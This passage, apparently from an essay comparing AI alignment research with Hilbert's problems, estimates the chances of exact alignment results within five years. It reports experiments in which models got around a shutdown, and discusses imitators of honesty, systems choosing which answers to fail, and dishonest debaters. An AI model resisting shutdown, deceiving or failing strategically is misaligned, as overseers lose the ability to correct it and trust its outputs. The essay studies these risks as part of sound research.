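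Other researchers expect to learn more from working systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considered most language models of the time "pretty well aligned", although he was very worried about later ones. Developers had reached that point without an agreed definition of alignment. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) doubts that a definition is possible, because it would need a stable set of human values. He sees AI safety as work that never ends, which would make it more like Hilbert's twenty-third problem than the tenth. His argument is about alignment as a whole, though, and smaller questions within it can still become exact, as the two examples show.

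The experiments on shutdown produced useful results without an exact definition of resistance, but the lack of one makes those results harder to interpret. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, all from 2025, got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% and 2% in two of them, but only to 72% in the third, Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then tested three leading models and eliminated the behaviour by explaining how to shut down, or why. Developers can use that finding immediately. But whether the models had resisted shutdown or misunderstood their instructions depends on what counts as resisting, and Thorstad and Schlatter's group interpret the results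 differently.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) explains why mathematics avoids this difficulty. When the task is to prove an exact theorem and a sound program checks the proof, training rewards exactly the result people want. In most other tasks the reward only approximates that result, and no general theory describes how far the two can differ.

### The chance of an answer within five years

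Bergal suggested that the waiting times of mathematical conjectures could serve as a starting guess for theoretical problems in AI, as far as the two are alike. If open questions have a half-life of H years and the rate is constant, the chance that a particular one gets an answer within five years is

1 − 2^(−5/H).

If answers come at a constant rate, the half-life of about 100 years for well-known conjectures gives a 3.4% chance of an answer within five years. The median wait of 58 years for the precise parts of Hilbert's list gives 5.8%. The median of 34 years, which leaves out the open parts, gives 9.7%.

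These figures apply to a question that is already exact. For one that is not, they have to be multiplied by the chance that somebody states it exactly in time. The same formula, with the median formalization time of 31 years, gives a chance of 11%. A determined effort might do better, since logicians needed only about eight years to define a mechanical process once they had a reason to. Using eight years raises the chance to 35%, but that estimate rests on a single case.

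| Half-life of exact questions | Already exact | 35% chance of an exact statement | 11% chance of an exact statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 3.4% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 58 years | 5.8% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 34 years | 9.7% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 14 months | 95% | 33% | 10% |

The last row uses a rate of about 60% a year, which is how fast people and AI systems have answered the best-known open problems since May 2026.

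Stating the question exactly is now the step that limits progress. Before 2026, stating and solving mattered about equally. With a half-life of 58 years, solving exactly stated questions twice as fast raises the chance of solving one within five years from 5.8% to 11.3%, which helps almost as much as doubling the chance of an exact statement. At the new rate, solving twice as fast raises that chance only from 95% to 99.8%, while doubling the chance of an exact statement still doubles the overall chance of an answer.

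The 95% may be too high for obscure questions, since OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6% of the problems it attempted for the October release. But even at half the 2026 rate it would be 78%, and stating the question exactly would still be the harder step. The multiplication also overestimates the chance of an answer, because it allows five years for the answer even if the exact statement arrives in the fourth. Correcting for this lowers the 1.0% in the table to about 0.5%, and the 10% to about 7%.

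We may also have less than five years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. These dates could move again, because less than three months earlier the group's fastest forecast had put the chance of the speed-up they now infer at under 4%. If there is only one year, the chance of answering an exactly stated question is 0.7%, 1.2% or 2.0% under the three older half-lives and 45% at the 2026 rate. The chance of getting an exact statement in that year falls to between 2% and 8%, so the combined chance at the 2026 rate is 1% to 4%.

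Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, is somewhat more hopeful about his own programme. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. That is several times higher than the historical rates suggest for so short a period, but ARC has already stated part of its plan as exact questions, and its researchers use AI heavily.

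An answer may also not be what people need. The results of Friedl and colleagues and Nayebi's result on single rewards are impossibility proofs. They show developers which methods not to rely on, but not how to build an honest or correctable system.

### How far the comparison holds

Hilbert's problems had no deadline, and little depended on when they were answered. A deadline can shorten the wait by giving people a reason to start, and for much of the tenth problem's history they lacked one. It can also lengthen the wait if urgent work crowds out slow conceptual work. Christiano puts the chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. He expects a slowdown to provide months or years, not decades, and much of that time would go to immediate threats. He therefore wants the slow conceptual work to begin before the emergency.

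Misreading one of Hilbert's problems, and so answering a replaced question, did little harm. In the twenty-first problem, for example, the main loss was that some research might have been done sooner. More is at stake if developers train a powerful system on a definition of honesty that leaves out something important, because they may find out only when they depend on the system. They could reduce the danger by testing several definitions against each other. But the honest system and the imitator in Friedl and colleagues' example give the same answers on every training case, so only harder cases or an inspection of the system's workings could tell them apart.

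Alignment's biggest advantage over Hilbert's problems is that an imperfect answer may be enough. The Riemann hypothesis allows no exceptions, whereas Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* requires only that people can obtain a significant portion of the benefits of superintelligent AI. Hilbert's vague requests also had useful partial answers, such as Kolmogorov's axioms of probability. But a looser standard still needs some exactness. UK AISI hopes for proofs that a training method succeeds except in a small share of cases. If that share is 0.1%, a system that answers a million questions fails on a thousand of them. If those failures were random, most might do little harm, but a system that could choose which questions to fail on could pick the ones where failure matters most. The guarantee therefore has to cover which answers are wrong as well as how many.

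Experiments can also correct people who have no exact definition, though they do this much less in pure mathematics. UK AISI credits experiments on debate with revealing that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need impossibly long to refute. Theorists could then state that weakness exactly and look for rules that remove it. This feedback is weakest on the problems that matter most. UK AISI warns that tasks people can check may be unusually easy to align, so success on them could hide failures elsewhere. Christiano doubts that seeing methods fail will suggest how to fix them, because a model that hacks a website for reward and one that tries to seize power may differ only in ability.

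AI systems may help state questions as well as answer them. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that the startup Resolution had AI agents put a major theorem of geometry, the resolution of singularities, into Lean in about a week, for an estimated $135,000. The company is using the result to extend a theory of how neural networks learn. But Heisuke Hironaka had proved the theorem in 1964, so the agents translated a statement that was already exact. Deciding what honesty or correction should mean is a different task, and a proposed definition is useful only if people agree that it captures what they wanted.

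Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, is optimistic about handing the whole task to AI systems. He argues that Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis for a long time with little supervision and did not misbehave, so similar systems could do safety research before they become too dangerous to trust. A commenter replied that this depends on a solution existing, and suspected that lasting control over a superintelligent system may not be possible. The record of Hilbert's problems cannot settle that disagreement. For the narrower task of agreeing on a statement, the closest precedent is the Yang–Mills proof. Experts settled on their tests within weeks, but they could draw on decades of earlier work, and no comparable work exists for questions about honesty and correction.
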